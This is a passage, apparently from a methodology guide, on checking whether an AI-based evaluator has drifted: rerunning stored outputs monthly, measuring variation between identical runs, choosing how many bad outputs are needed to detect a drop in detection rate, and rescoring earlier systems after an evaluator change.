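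| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Run the stored set every month, since a provider can change a model without changing its name. |

A few changed verdicts are normal. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran one judge twice on 82 items, 11 verdicts changed. The developer should therefore also run the old version twice, as in the test of reasoning modes, to see how many verdicts change between identical runs.

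The stored set needs enough bad outputs to reveal a decline. Suppose an evaluator used to catch 90% of them. With 150 bad outputs in each of two separate samples, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 78%. Having the same chance of detecting a fall to 85% takes about 680 in each. Running both versions of the evaluator on the same outputs usually takes fewer. A random sample of ordinary traffic may contain almost no bad outputs, so the developer should save every confirmed one for later tests.

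If the evaluator used for published results changes, the developer should rescore the stored answers of earlier systems with the new version. Otherwise, a two-point gain for the latest system could come entirely from the new evaluator giving higher scores.
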